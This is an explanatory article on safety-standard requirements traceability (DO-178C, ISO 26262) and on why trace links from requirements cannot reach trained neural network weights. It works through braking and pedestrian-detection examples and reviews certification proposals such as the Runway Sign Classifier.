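# Traceability from safety requirements to trained neural network weights

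## What traceability is and what safety standards use it for

Requirements traceability means recording, for each thing a piece of software must do, where that requirement came from and which parts of the design, code and tests address it. Safety standards for software in aircraft, cars and chemical plants require it. Assessors can use these records to find out why a function exists, or whether a safety requirement was tested, without reading the whole program.

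The idea of traceability is nearly as old as software engineering. Borg (2012), in *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation*, finds it in a paper from the 1968 NATO conference on the subject, and by the 1980s several development standards had rules about it. In 1994, Gotel and Finkelstein noted that the field had no common definition, and theirs is now the one researchers cite most. They define requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards, from its origins through specification and development to deployment and use, including every round of refinement.

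A trace link is a recorded connection between two development artifacts. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, define an artifact as any document that a team delivers with the software, such as source code, test results or plans. The link is often just a comment above a function that gives a requirement's number. Some teams instead keep a traceability matrix, a table of requirements and their artifacts. Traceability is bidirectional when an engineer can follow links from each requirement to its implementation and from each piece of implementation back to a requirement. NASA's handbook page on bidirectional traceability, *SWE-052*, allows one requirement to lead to several design elements and one design element to serve several requirements.

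### The chain from requirement to code

DO-178C, the guidance for software on board aircraft, lays out the chain most plainly. The standards organization RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished the guidance in 2011. The chain begins with system requirements, which state what the aircraft system as a whole must do. Engineers derive high-level requirements from the system requirements assigned to software, and each one states something the software must do. These are usually too coarse to program from, so the engineers refine them into low-level requirements, which DO-178C defines as requirements from which a programmer can write source code directly, "without further information".

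Aravantinos and Diehl point out that engineers can refine a requirement into smaller ones only after they have divided the function into smaller functions to carry them. DO-178C therefore has two artifacts at this stage, the low-level requirements and a software architecture that fixes the components and their interfaces. *P10.STM Sample* (2023), a consultancy's review checklist, has a separate question for each link: system requirements to high-level requirements, high-level to low-level requirements, low-level requirements to source code, and requirements to test cases. For each one, the reviewer has to confirm that the association runs both ways.

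ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also requires traceability, but its chain starts earlier, with hazards. Sahar Kokaly of General Motors describes the sequence in a short paper in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017). Engineers analyze what could go wrong and state safety goals. They refine the goals into functional safety requirements, then into technical safety requirements that refer to particular components, and then into separate software and hardware safety requirements. The chain ends with evidence (test results, analyses, expert opinion), which engineers use in a document called the safety case to argue that the system meets each goal. A software safety requirement corresponds roughly to a high-level requirement in aviation, and the design of a single software unit corresponds roughly to the low-level requirements.

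### A small example

In a car that can brake by itself, one rule for the hand-written part of the software might be that the car should stop braking if the driver floors the accelerator.

- HLR-7: When the accelerator pedal reaches 90% of its travel, the software shall cancel any automatic brake request within 100 milliseconds.

A programmer can't implement this yet without knowing which function does the canceling, in what form the pedal position arrives, and how often the function runs. The designers decide that a function called `brake_request` will have final control over braking, and write two low-level requirements.

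- LLR-7.1: `brake_request` shall return 0 if `pedal_pct` is 90 or more, and shall otherwise return `demand` unchanged.
- LLR-7.2: The scheduler shall call `brake_request` every 20 milliseconds.

Now the code for LLR-7.1 almost writes itself, and the comment on its first line is the trace link:

```c
/* LLR-7.1 */
int brake_request(int demand, int pedal_pct) {
    if (pedal_pct >= 90) return 0;
    return demand;
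}
```

Two test cases are linked to it. In TC-7.1a, the demand is 60 and the pedal position is 89, and the output should be 60. TC-7.1b changes the pedal position to 90, and the output should be 0. A further test, TC-7, checks the high-level requirement on the real hardware. A tester presses the pedal during automatic braking and times the release.

The first fault that links can expose is code that implements no requirement. Suppose a reviewer later finds an extra line at the top of the function, `if (service_mode) demand = demand / 2;`. The reviewer follows the link up to LLR-7.1 and finds nothing about a service mode. Perhaps a technician wanted gentler braking on a test rig and forgot to remove the line. In a customer's car, it could halve the braking in an emergency. NASA calls items without a parent "orphans" and has the project team discuss whether the software needs them. If it does,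 the team adds the missing requirement.

The comment above the function covers the whole function, though, including the extra line, so only a reader who compares the code with the requirement would notice that line. DO-178C therefore also has a mechanical check called structural coverage, which *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains. The team runs the tests it wrote from the requirements and looks for code that never runs. Neither TC-7.1a nor TC-7.1b switches service mode on, so the halving never runs, and someone has to account for that code.

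The opposite fault is a requirement that nobody implemented. Say the designers add LLR-7.3: if the pedal sensor reports a failure, `brake_request` shall ignore the pedal and return `demand`. HLR-7 has nothing about broken sensors, so this is what DO-178C calls a derived requirement, one that comes out of the design work, and the developers must pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Then the programmer goes on holiday and the code never gets written. Every existing test still passes. The matrix, however, now has a hole in it:

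| High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLR-7 | LLR-7.1 | `brake_request` | TC-7.1a, TC-7.1b |
| HLR-7 | LLR-7.2 | scheduler table | TC-7.2 |
| (derived) | LLR-7.3 | missing | missing |
| missing | missing | service-mode line | missing |

### What a link is worth

A trace link records somebody's judgment that a piece of code exists because of a particular requirement. It doesn't prove that the code meets the requirement. If the programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=`, the comment and the matrix would look the same, but the car would keep braking with the pedal at 90%. TC-7.1b would catch the mistake. Aravantinos and Diehl regard traces as a pragmatic substitute for the proper argument that engineers would ideally write. Traces at least force people to think about a justification.

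Some teams do write the argument down. Each entry in NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* pairs a clause of the standard with the steps of the company's process that satisfy it, and explains why those steps are enough. The process also lets engineers write requirements as formal contracts in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, and a tool then proves that the code fulfills them. In that case the proof serves as the argument, and the traceability link shows where to find it.

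In practice, according to *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (2024), several researchers have shown that even teams in regulated industries often create links ad hoc, possibly as an afterthought for certification, and that the links can be incomplete, wrong or contradictory.

Links also become outdated. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that links in the usual requirements tools are only metadata about intended relationships, so a developer can delete the function that implements a requirement without any warning from the tool.

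Even a perfect set of trace links depends on the quality of the top-level requirements. In a project for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon's *Explicate ’78* (2018) reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found that this argument relies heavily on a separate safety process to supply good system requirements. If those requirements overlook a hazard, a team can follow the guidance faithfully and still correctly implement bad requirements. They also found no objective that directly requires showing that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. Traceability can reveal that a requirement such as LLR-7.3 was never implemented only if someone wrote that requirement in the first place.

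### Assurance levels

A team has to show more of the chain when a failure could do more harm. DO-178C has five design assurance levels (DALs), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no safety effect. The system safety assessment sets the level, and each level except E has its own list of objectives.

At level D, the high-level requirements must trace to the system requirements, and tests must show that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements. The objectives for developing low-level requirements and source code apply only at levels A, B and C. An assessor can therefore treat level D software almost as a black box, and Dmitriev and colleagues use the absence of those objectives to argue for certifying neural networks at that level. Level B mostly adds independence requirements and stricter coverage, and level A adds more of both.

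Level D does without low-level requirements, so it is not obvious what they contribute at the higher levels. Holloway and Graydon first considered putting them in the main argument that the software does its job safely. They then moved them to a second argument, about whether the evidence justifies confidence in the first, and several DO-178C experts agreed. If they are right, the detailed links mainly give people better grounds for believing that the software is correct, which matters more when a mistake would have worse consequences.

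ISO 26262 has a similar scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), but in reverse order, with D the most demanding. The standard's tables mark development methods as recommended or highly recommended for each level. NVIDIA abbreviates these ratings with lower-case and capital letters, so "abCD" means recommended at A and B and highly recommended at C and D.

### Neural networks and the pedestrian braking function

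All of this assumes that a person wrote the code. A neural network is a different kind of program, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Engineers choose the architecture, or the arrangement of the layers, but not the weights.

Training sets the weights. Engineers collect training data, such as camera images in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians, and define a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the network's outputs are. A training program then runs the network on some of the examples, computes the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this many times. The team then usually freezes the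 weights and ships them without the loss function. Borg, Englund and Durán, in the collection by Antoniol and colleagues, note that a deep network often has hundreds of millions of weights, and they ask where the trace from a requirement such as stopping for crossing pedestrians should end.

A camera-based pedestrian braking function makes the question concrete. It takes in images from a camera behind the windshield, finds pedestrians and other road users in them, and outputs a brake demand. Four requirements apply to it:

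- R1: The function shall detect a pedestrian in the vehicle's path at 10 to 50 meters, by day and by night.
- R2: Brake demand shall not fall as closing speed rises. (Closing speed is how fast the gap between car and pedestrian shrinks.)
- R3: The function shall not report one object as both pedestrian and vehicle.
- R4: The function shall not lose a detected pedestrian for more than three consecutive frames. (A frame is one camera image.)

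All four are high-level requirements in DO-178C's terms, and under ISO 26262 they would be software safety requirements derived from a safety goal about not hitting people. The time margins are tight. A car at 50 kilometers per hour goes from 50 meters to 10 in just under three seconds. At 30 camera frames a second, the three frames in R4 last a tenth of a second, in which the car moves about 1.4 meters.

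The four requirements differ greatly in how easily an engineer could implement them by hand. R2 relates two numbers, and a programmer could satisfy it in a few lines much like `brake_request`. R3 constrains a list of outputs, and R4 needs some memory from one frame to the next, but people write code for such requirements too. R1 is harder because a programmer would need a low-level requirement that specifies which patterns of pixels count as a "pedestrian".

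## Why trace links stop at the trained weights

An engineer can easily link R1, the requirement to detect pedestrians at 10 to 50 meters, to the file that holds the network's weights, but that file contains millions of numbers. Three separate obstacles prevent a more specific link: nobody can write low-level requirements for the function, each weight serves many requirements, and training makes a behavior likely without guaranteeing it. The first obstacle does not apply to some networks, but the other two apply to all but a few.

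### No low-level requirement to link to

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that functions like R1 lack low-level requirements by nature, and that the difficulty comes more from the function than from neural networks as a technique. If engineers could refine R1 into a software architecture and low-level requirements, then by DO-178C's definition a programmer could write the code from them, and the team wouldn't need a network. Teams turn to networks because such attempts have failed. In computer vision, engineers spent decades breaking the problem down by hand, and then networks whose intermediate steps came from training outperformed their work.

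The argument applies well to R1. A rule such as "a pedestrian is an upright region, taller than it is wide" needs an exception for a crouching child, then another for someone half hidden by a parked car, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

It fits R2 and R4 much less well, since programmers can implement both by hand. If a team trains one network to go straight from camera images to brake demand, R2 loses its low-level requirements through a design choice. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) recommends the opposite choice. The report comes from a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds a camera system for spotting other aircraft. In that system, the network handles one image at a time, and conventional software joins the detections into tracks. With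 a similar design, a hand-written tracker would implement R4 and a hand-written brake controller would implement R2, both with ordinary trace links, but R1 would still lack such links.

Some networks do jobs that engineers can specify. Dmitriev and colleagues list the efficient calculation of aircraft dynamics as an aerospace use, and engineers have equations for that. Low-level requirements can exist in such a case, although no particular weight corresponds to a particular equation.

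Dmitriev and colleagues also propose getting around the problem by treating the trained network as the low-level requirements. A trained network is a list of simple arithmetic operations with fixed numbers, so a programmer can write source code from it, perhaps with an added text specification for the matrix library. The idea comes from model-based development, in which engineers build a design model and derive the code from it. This seems to satisfy the wording of DO-178C, because an instruction like "multiply this input by 0.25" leaves a programmer nothing to guess.

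There is still a gap one level up, though. Someone now has to trace the network to the high-level requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues assume that nobody can in practice map weight values to particular functions. They also accept that a team couldn't show that its tests cover the requirements expressed by the network. Their proposal works only because they restrict it to level D, where low-level requirements aren't needed.

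### One weight, many requirements

Adding up all the training steps for one weight gives

*w*(final) = *w*(initial) − *η* (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₜ)

where *η* is again the step size and each *g* is the gradient, ∂*L*/∂*w*, at one step, computed with the weights as they stood at that moment. If the team has labeled every training example with the requirement it serves, this sum looks like just what traceability needs. Every final weight is a starting value plus an itemized list of contributions.

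A network with two weights can show the problem. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, a score for "pedestrian". The input *x*₁ is 1 if the image contains an upright shape, and *x*₂ is 1 in daylight. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each weight is the error (output minus target) times that weight's input. The step size is 0.5 and both weights start at 0.

The training program first processes a day example, a pedestrian in daylight, with inputs (1, 1) and target 1. The output is 0, the error is −1, and both weights rise to 0.5. The network now gives the right answer by day. But its output for an upright shape at night, (1, 0), has also risen from 0 to 0.5, although the program has not yet processed any night images.

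The next example is a signpost at night, with inputs (1, 0) and target 0. The output is 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and *w*₁ falls by 0.25. The other weight doesn't change because its input is 0. This update improves the night output but lowers the day output from 1.0 to 0.75.

| Stage | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Day output (1, 1) | Night output (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the day example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
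| After the night example | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

So *w*₁ traces to both examples, with 0.5 from the day example and −0.25 from the night example. Even this exact record is misleading, because it depends on the order of the examples. If the program processes the night example first, the output is already 0, so the gradient is 0 and the weights don't change. The day example then moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), and training ends with a recorded contribution of 0 from the night example instead of −0.25.

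In this toy network, one cell of a trace matrix stays blank because the night example never changed *w*₂. Training a real network on thousands of varied images, including day and night scenes, near and far pedestrians, and vehicles, changes nearly every weight. A matrix with R1 to R4 as rows and a hundred million weights as columns would have a tick in almost every cell. A full matrix carries no information, because a reader could fill in any cell without looking. It can't reveal an orphan such as the service-mode line in `brake_request`, or a hole such as the missing code for LLR-7.3. Any change to R1 would flag every weight. Aravantinos and Diehl object similarly to linking a whole dataset to one requirement, because the link doesn't justify any particular item in the dataset.

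Ordinary programs also share code among requirements, so sharing doesn't fully explain why trace links stop at the weights. A matrix multiplication routine may serve dozens of requirements, but an engineer can still write a low-level requirement for it ("return the product of the two matrices") and test it alone. Nobody can specify *w*₁ alone, because whether 0.25 is a good value depends on the other weight. Cima and colleagues similarly write that people can take apart a network's inputs and its sequence of computations, but not its parameters.

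A team could trace each weight only to the training examples that influenced it most. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that training software could do this automatically, but they reject the idea because a reviewer who can't tell what a neuron does gains little from knowing which images shaped it. Cima and colleagues rate other methods of looking inside a network's weights mostly as sanity checks.

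Engineers sometimes prune a network by deleting weights that contribute little, which resembles removing orphan code. Cima and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers pruned VGG-16, an image classifier, and then trained it further. The pruned network needed about 30% less arithmetic, and its error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. The remaining weights may have taken over the work of the deleted ones during the further training, so the result doesn't point to dead code the way a harmless deletion of that size would in an ordinary program. Cima and colleagues leave open whether pruning counts as removing dead code under DO-178C.

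### Training makes a behavior likely

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, attributes to CoDANN II a sentence describing the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". That sentence does not appear in the seven chapters of CoDANN II's public version. The idea is sound, but Zietsman blurs it by adding that AI systems can give different outputs for identical inputs. Chatbots do so because they pick words partly at random. A pedestrian detector with frozen weights gives the same output every time for the same image, and Cima and colleagues also assume that their own model is deterministic, setting aside small hardware effects. They call the performance guarantees "probabilistic in nature, as with any sensor", meaning that the outputs are right on average but any single one may be wrong.

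Chance therefore enters through the situations the network meets, both in training and on the road. R1 covers every pedestrian in the stated range, but training lowers the average loss on a sample of images, so the team has to infer how the network will perform on the other pedestrians in that range.

If the program keeps alternating the toy network's two examples, each further round shrinks both errors by a quarter, and the weights approach (0, 1). The conflict between day and night disappears, and the loss falls to almost zero. Yet for an empty road in daylight, (0, 1), the network's output is close to 1, which means "pedestrian". The network has learned to detect daylight because the training data contained no empty road, even though every step of the arithmetic was correct.

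In a similar real case from Cima and colleagues, a network trained to find aircraft reported a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included helicopters whose rotors rest on a roughly triangular part, which looks a bit like a cone. In hand-written code, a rule that matched cones would be an orphan that a reviewer could find and delete, but the network has no such line. Structural coverage wouldn't help either, since one random input can run 100% of a network's code, according to earlier work that Dmitriev and colleagues quote.

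Learning theory does offer guarantees, but they don't lead back to the weights. Cima and colleagues give a classical bound on the gap between a network's error on its training data and its expected error on new data. With probability above 1 − *δ*,

gap ≤ √( (*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n* )

where *n* is the number of independently drawn examples and *d*, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the architecture is. No individual weight appears in the formula, because the bound covers every setting of the weights that the architecture allows. It is also very loose for large networks. With *d* at 100 million, getting the gap below 0.1 would take roughly 73 billion examples. Cima and colleagues mention other kinds of bounds, and guarantees based on testing.

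All of these are statements about averages. If pedestrians beyond 30 meters at night make up 1% of the images, a network could miss them all and still be right 99% of the time. Cima and colleagues warn about this and want teams to study the average error separately for different parts of the operating conditions.

### Is this asking too much of networks?

Trace links never proved correctness in ordinary code either, as the mistyped `>=` in `brake_request` showed. Engineers also rarely read the machine code that a compiler generates. Cima and colleagues point out that modern collision-avoidance systems may use complex lookup tables produced by an optimization algorithm, and they compare these tables to neural networks. The usual statistical guarantees don't depend on how training went, so a team can evaluate the final network directly on the hardware that will run it.

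This is right about correctness, because good tests of the finished network show more about whether it detects pedestrians than any trace matrix could.

The comparison with generated code is weaker because a compiler starts from source code that already specifies the behavior. Engineers can link requirements to that source and then check whether the compiler preserved its meaning. DO-178C requires them to qualify a tool (show that they can rely on it) when it replaces a step of the process and nobody verifies its output. Cima and colleagues consider treating the training setup as such a tool but suspect that it might be impossible to qualify. TensorFlow, a common training framework, had more than 9,500 C++ source files in 2021.

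The toy network trained without errors but still learned to detect daylight. An engineer can show that a compiler's output is wrong by comparing it with the source code, but the training examples contain no statement about empty roads to compare the network with. Aravantinos and Diehl add that people who distrust a code generator can inspect ordinary generated code by hand, but they can't usefully inspect weights.

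The reply also leaves out the uses of trace links beyond supporting claims of correctness. In the collection by Antoniol and colleagues, Patrick Mäder reports an experiment in which 71 people did real programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With links they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. Presumably the links helped because they showed people which code to open. A link from R1 to a file of a hundred million weights doesn't show an engineer which weights to inspect, or lead to anything the engineer could edit.

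### Where the links could end instead

In the same collection, Borg, Englund and Durán (2017) asked whether trace links must point to specific parts of the network or whether developers should instead trace to training examples, such as a million images of crossing pedestrians. They named three possible end points: a "safety cage" around the network, a human-interpretable model of the network, and the examples used for training and testing. *Explainability First!* (Borg, 2019) lists finer-grained end points, from the source code that calls a machine-learning library, through the model, its architecture and its weights, to individual training examples. Borg suspected that safety assessors might need several of these, since safety evidence tends to aim to be exhaustive.

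A safety cage monitors the network and intervenes when its output looks unsafe. Engineers can trace a cage written in ordinary code as they would any other software. Cima and colleagues object that recognizing an unsafe condition can be as hard as the original task. A cage could limit how hard the car brakes, but to flag a pedestrian the network missed, it would have to detect the pedestrian itself. They also doubt that a simpler model of a complex network can be both faithful to it and easy to understand.

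Training examples are more promising trace targets. A reviewer can look at an image, see a pedestrian at 40 meters in the dark, and agree that it belongs in the dataset because of R1. That link can be as good as one from a requirement to a line of code. However, the only link from the image to the weights is the sum of gradient steps.

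## What can stand in for low-level requirements and source code

A team that wants to certify a neural network under DO-178C must decide what will serve as the low-level requirements and source code that the guidance expects. Aravantinos and Diehl propose using what engineers prepare for training and what training produces. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network as the low-level requirements and writing ordinary source code from it.

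### Two ways to fill the gap

Since low-level requirements contain everything a programmer needs to write the code, Aravantinos and Diehl look for everything a training program needs to produce the network. They identify the training dataset, the architecture and the "learning configuration", their name for all the other settings that affect training, such as the loss function and the step size. The configuration also includes random seeds and software and hardware versions, since a team can't repeat a training run exactly without them.

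They then split the source code into the inference code, which engineers write to run the network's layers on a new image, and the weight values, which training supplies.

Dmitriev and colleagues move training out of the software project. The system engineers train the network and hand it over as a finished design, and the software team writes code from it. The written requirements for the network then count as both system requirements and high-level software requirements.

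| DO-178C artifact | Aravantinos and Diehl | Dmitriev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Unchanged | Written requirements from which the team trains the network |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture, learning configuration | The trained network |
| Source code | Inference code and weight values | Code written from the trained network |
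| Tests of high-level requirements | Validation and test datasets | Tests written from the requirements |
| Tests of low-level requirements | None | Runs of the trained network on test data |

Some links are easy to record under the first proposal. For example, the weights should trace to the version of the dataset they were trained on, because teams often lose track of which version they used. To connect high-level requirements to individual images, Aravantinos and Diehl add a "domain coverage model", which breaks the operating conditions into parts.

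Neither proposal connects R1, the pedestrian detection requirement, to particular weights. The trace breaks between the training inputs and the weights in the first proposal, and one level higher, between the written requirements and the trained network, in the second.

### Tracing the engineers' decisions

Engineers mostly choose an architecture by trying one, measuring the result and trying another. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest recording this process, since a reviewer who can't understand the weights may still understand the decisions. In their "trial-and-error traces", each version of the network links to its predecessor and to the predecessor's score on a fixed metric, and the engineer must justify the change. The metric should suit the function. For example, a team might tolerate mistaking a car for a pedestrian but not a pedestrian for a car.

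For the pedestrian network, the record might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Change | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small standard network | 9.0% |
| V2 | Four more layers | 6.5% |
| V3 | Night images count double in the loss | 5.1% |

A reviewer who wonders why night images count double can find the reason at V3. But if the team later decides that misses within 20 meters matter more, it has to recheck the whole chain, because V2 may turn out worse than V1 on the new metric. V3 might also miss fewer pedestrians overall but more by day, and a single score would not show that loss.

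Aravantinos and Diehl concede that a developer can cheat by delivering only the last version and claiming it was the first attempt. Requiring every chain to start from a catalog of approved simple networks wouldn't stop this, because the developer could still hide every step in between. Limiting each step, say to one added layer, would make hiding harder but would also block legitimate work, since some networks improve only after several new layers. They leave the problem open, and add that suppliers may object to a record that reveals their trade secrets.

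Hidden versions also distort the score. If a team tries 200 networks on the same images and keeps the best, part of its higher score is luck. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore keep a separate test dataset that the team uses only once, after the last iteration.

SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the three anonymous reviews in an appendix. One reviewer liked the pragmatic approach but found the restrictions severe (the paper assumes, for example, that the dataset never changes). Another praised the links between versions and metric gains, but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. Ordinary trace links don't give that confidence either. The third reviewer complained that each main idea got about half a page, with no concrete metric and no evaluation.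 This seems the most serious objection to trial-and-error traces, because without a trial on a real project, it's hard to know whether engineers would keep the record honestly or whether an assessor would learn much from it.

### Why the trained network passes at level D only

Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the gap in the traceability chain doesn't prevent a network from complying at that level. A team can review R1 like any other requirement and test the finished program on images of pedestrians. Allowing this gap is reasonable because failures at level D have only minor effects.

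At level C, a trained network does not meet the objectives for tracing low-level requirements and covering them with tests, because nobody can match its weights to functions. Reviewers must also check that the low-level requirements are accurate and consistent, which they can't do by reading weights. Dmitriev and colleagues think that running the network on test data could largely replace this review, as simulation does in model-based development.

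Dmitriev and colleagues also rule out storing the weights as a parameter data file, a table that changes a program's behavior without changing its code, because developers would have to verify all the resulting behavior. However, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) does put the weights in such a file.

### The Runway Sign Classifier

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) applies the level D approach to a hypothetical product. A camera on a taxiing aircraft takes pictures, a network finds the airport signs in them, and ordinary text-recognition software reads the signs. The simplest variant reads the signs aloud to the pilot, who can still see them, so level D is enough. A second variant warns the pilot about signs such as "do not enter" and brakes the aircraft if the pilot doesn't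 react, which requires level C. A third would guide an aircraft that taxis by itself, which would require level B or A.

The upper part of the chain looks normal. One system requirement is to recognize signs less than 75 meters away, and the matching network requirement is to recognize signs 10 to 30 pixels tall in a 128 by 128 pixel image. Below that level, the team had only data and training. It counted the training images as part of the high-level requirements, whereas Aravantinos and Diehl put them one level lower. It put the test images in folders named after the requirements.

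The team made 500 images with the FlightGear flight simulator and used 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. It also took about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network, a standard object detector called YOLOv2, found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test images, above the required 95%.

That figure probably overstates how well the network performs. Dmitriev and colleagues returned to training whenever the network did poorly on the test images, and enlarged the dataset from 100 to 500 images as they did so. They also call the figure "precision", but they divide correct detections by the number of real signs, which most researchers call recall. False alarms don't lower it, although a separate set of test images did include objects with text on them that weren't signs. When the team investigated the failures, it mostly found too few training images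 for some condition or badly placed bounding boxes in the simulated data, both of which engineers can fix without understanding the network's weights.

#### From level D to level C

*Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes reaching level C through the design of the system around the network. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype of the braking variant with two networks and a safety monitor. If the networks are different enough, a fault in one should cause them to disagree, so each network needs to meet only level D.

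The team kept YOLOv2, which finds signs in a single pass, and added Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Different people built the two networks, one in MATLAB and the other in Python. The team trained Faster R-CNN on images made with another simulator, X-Plane, and kept the two datasets in separate repositories. Faster R-CNN reached an average precision of 100% on its test images.

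The monitor passes on YOLOv2's output only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and the result must be at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can therefore be offset sideways by half their width and still count as agreeing. On the test images, the average overlap was 0.66. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1, but the curve the team fitted to the data implies about 0.15. The team chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Under the fitted curve, the monitor would reject about 2% of detections for poor overlap.

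Dmitriev and colleagues also improved the links between requirements and data. They wrote data requirements covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and several ranges of distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged the images accordingly, and the tool DataTrace built a matrix linking the images to the requirements and a chart of how many images served each requirement. Another tool, DVC, tracked dataset versions. The links run in both directions, and reviewers checked a sample of them.

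However, the data requirements don't cover the full range of the system requirement. They specify distances from 10 to 16 meters, but the system requirement covers every sign closer than 75 meters. Even if every image in the matrix had a correct tag and every data requirement had plenty of images, most of the required range would still have no data requirement. The project was a demonstration with arbitrary numbers in its system requirements, but a real team could make the same mistake.

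#### What stayed untraced

Dmitriev and colleagues analyzed 23 objectives that come in above level D. They report that they met 14 directly, covered 4 about executable code by testing the networks themselves, and justified 5 through the two-network design. In their own table, however, only four entries rest on that design. The remaining entry, an analysis of how components pass data and control to each other, was outside the scope of the study. The four are:

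- identifying derived requirements and reporting them to the safety assessors;
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level requirements;
- showing that tests cover the low-level requirements;
- showing that tests cover the structure of the code.

The second network supplies none of these, but it makes some of them matter less. If one network has learned to mistake a billboard for a sign, the other may not have, in which case the monitor blocks the false report. This works only when the networks fail on different images. Both learned from simulated scenes, so they could share a weakness in real glare or rain. Dmitriev and colleagues don't report how often both networks make the same mistake, and they left the autonomous variant for later work.

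The design also fits pedestrian braking less well. Suppose two networks each detect 95% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent. If the monitor required both networks to agree, the car would detect only about 90% of pedestrians, which makes R1 harder to meet. If either network could trigger braking, the car would detect 99.75%, but it would also brake for either network's false alarms.

### From the frozen network to the code

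The chain is in much better shape below the trained network. Once training has ended, engineers can write down what the network computes as a list of operations, the connections between them and the weights. They can then trace code to that description. The toy pedestrian detector, which ended up with weights close to 0 and 1, needs only one operation:

```c
/* NET-1: weighted sum, weights 0 and 1 */
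float pedestrian_score(float upright, float daylight) {
    return 0.0f * upright + 1.0f * daylight;
}
```

A reviewer can match every term to the description and test the function against it. The code is correct even though the network detects daylight instead of pedestrians. A larger network has the same limitation unless its designers train some layers to represent concepts that people can understand.

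For this half of the chain, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), in slides on their draft aviation standard, treat a deployed network as software that is either correct or incorrect. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, work out what a correct copy means. They distinguish four levels of detail at which a description can fix the computation:

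- The first level is the pure mathematics, as in *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.
- The second adds the number format, such as 32-bit floating point, and the result when a number is too large for it.
- The third adds the order of operations, because rounding can make (*a* + *b*) + *c* differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*).
- The fourth adds the hardware. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition, for example, and round once instead of twice.

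A copy that matches at the fourth level gives identical results down to the last bit. That can be very expensive, because the team may have to reverse-engineer the training software. Valot and colleagues therefore allow small differences and calculate how large they can be. Let *f* be the true value, *f*₁ the trained network's output and *f*₂ the output of the code on the aircraft's computer. Then

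|*f*₂ − *f*| ≤ |*f*₁ − *f*| + |*f*₂ − *f*₁|

If the requirement allows an error of at most *R*, and the trained network's largest error is *E*, the code may differ from the network by up to *R* − *E*. The team derives similar margins for other metrics and applies the smallest one.

One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error was 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, a margin of about 0.44. The requirement for *R*², the share of variation in the true values that the estimates explain, was far stricter. The network reached 0.841 and needed 0.83, a margin of only 0.008. On an embedded processor, the code differed from the network by at most 0.0000007 across 4,288 samples, less than a ten-thousandth of that margin. A version with 12-bit integers, which the team ran on an ordinary server, differed by about 0.02 and failed.

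For this comparison, the software engineers need only the network's outputs and the margin, not the true weights. Detectors need more care, because a tiny change can push a score across the threshold between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". For classifiers, Valot and colleagues shift the scores by various amounts and measure how far the accuracy could fall.

The team's comparison covers only the sampled inputs, so it doesn't prove that the code stays within the margin everywhere. The team names such a proof as future work. Some steps between the trained networks and the code also depend on trust. The team exported its networks to ONNX, a common exchange format, and had to adjust the exported files before the code generators would accept them. None of the generators it considered supported the main operation in the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a modeling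 tool for safety-critical software. ONNX still lacks a formal definition of what its operations mean, as *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) points out, so an "exact" description in that format can be ambiguous.

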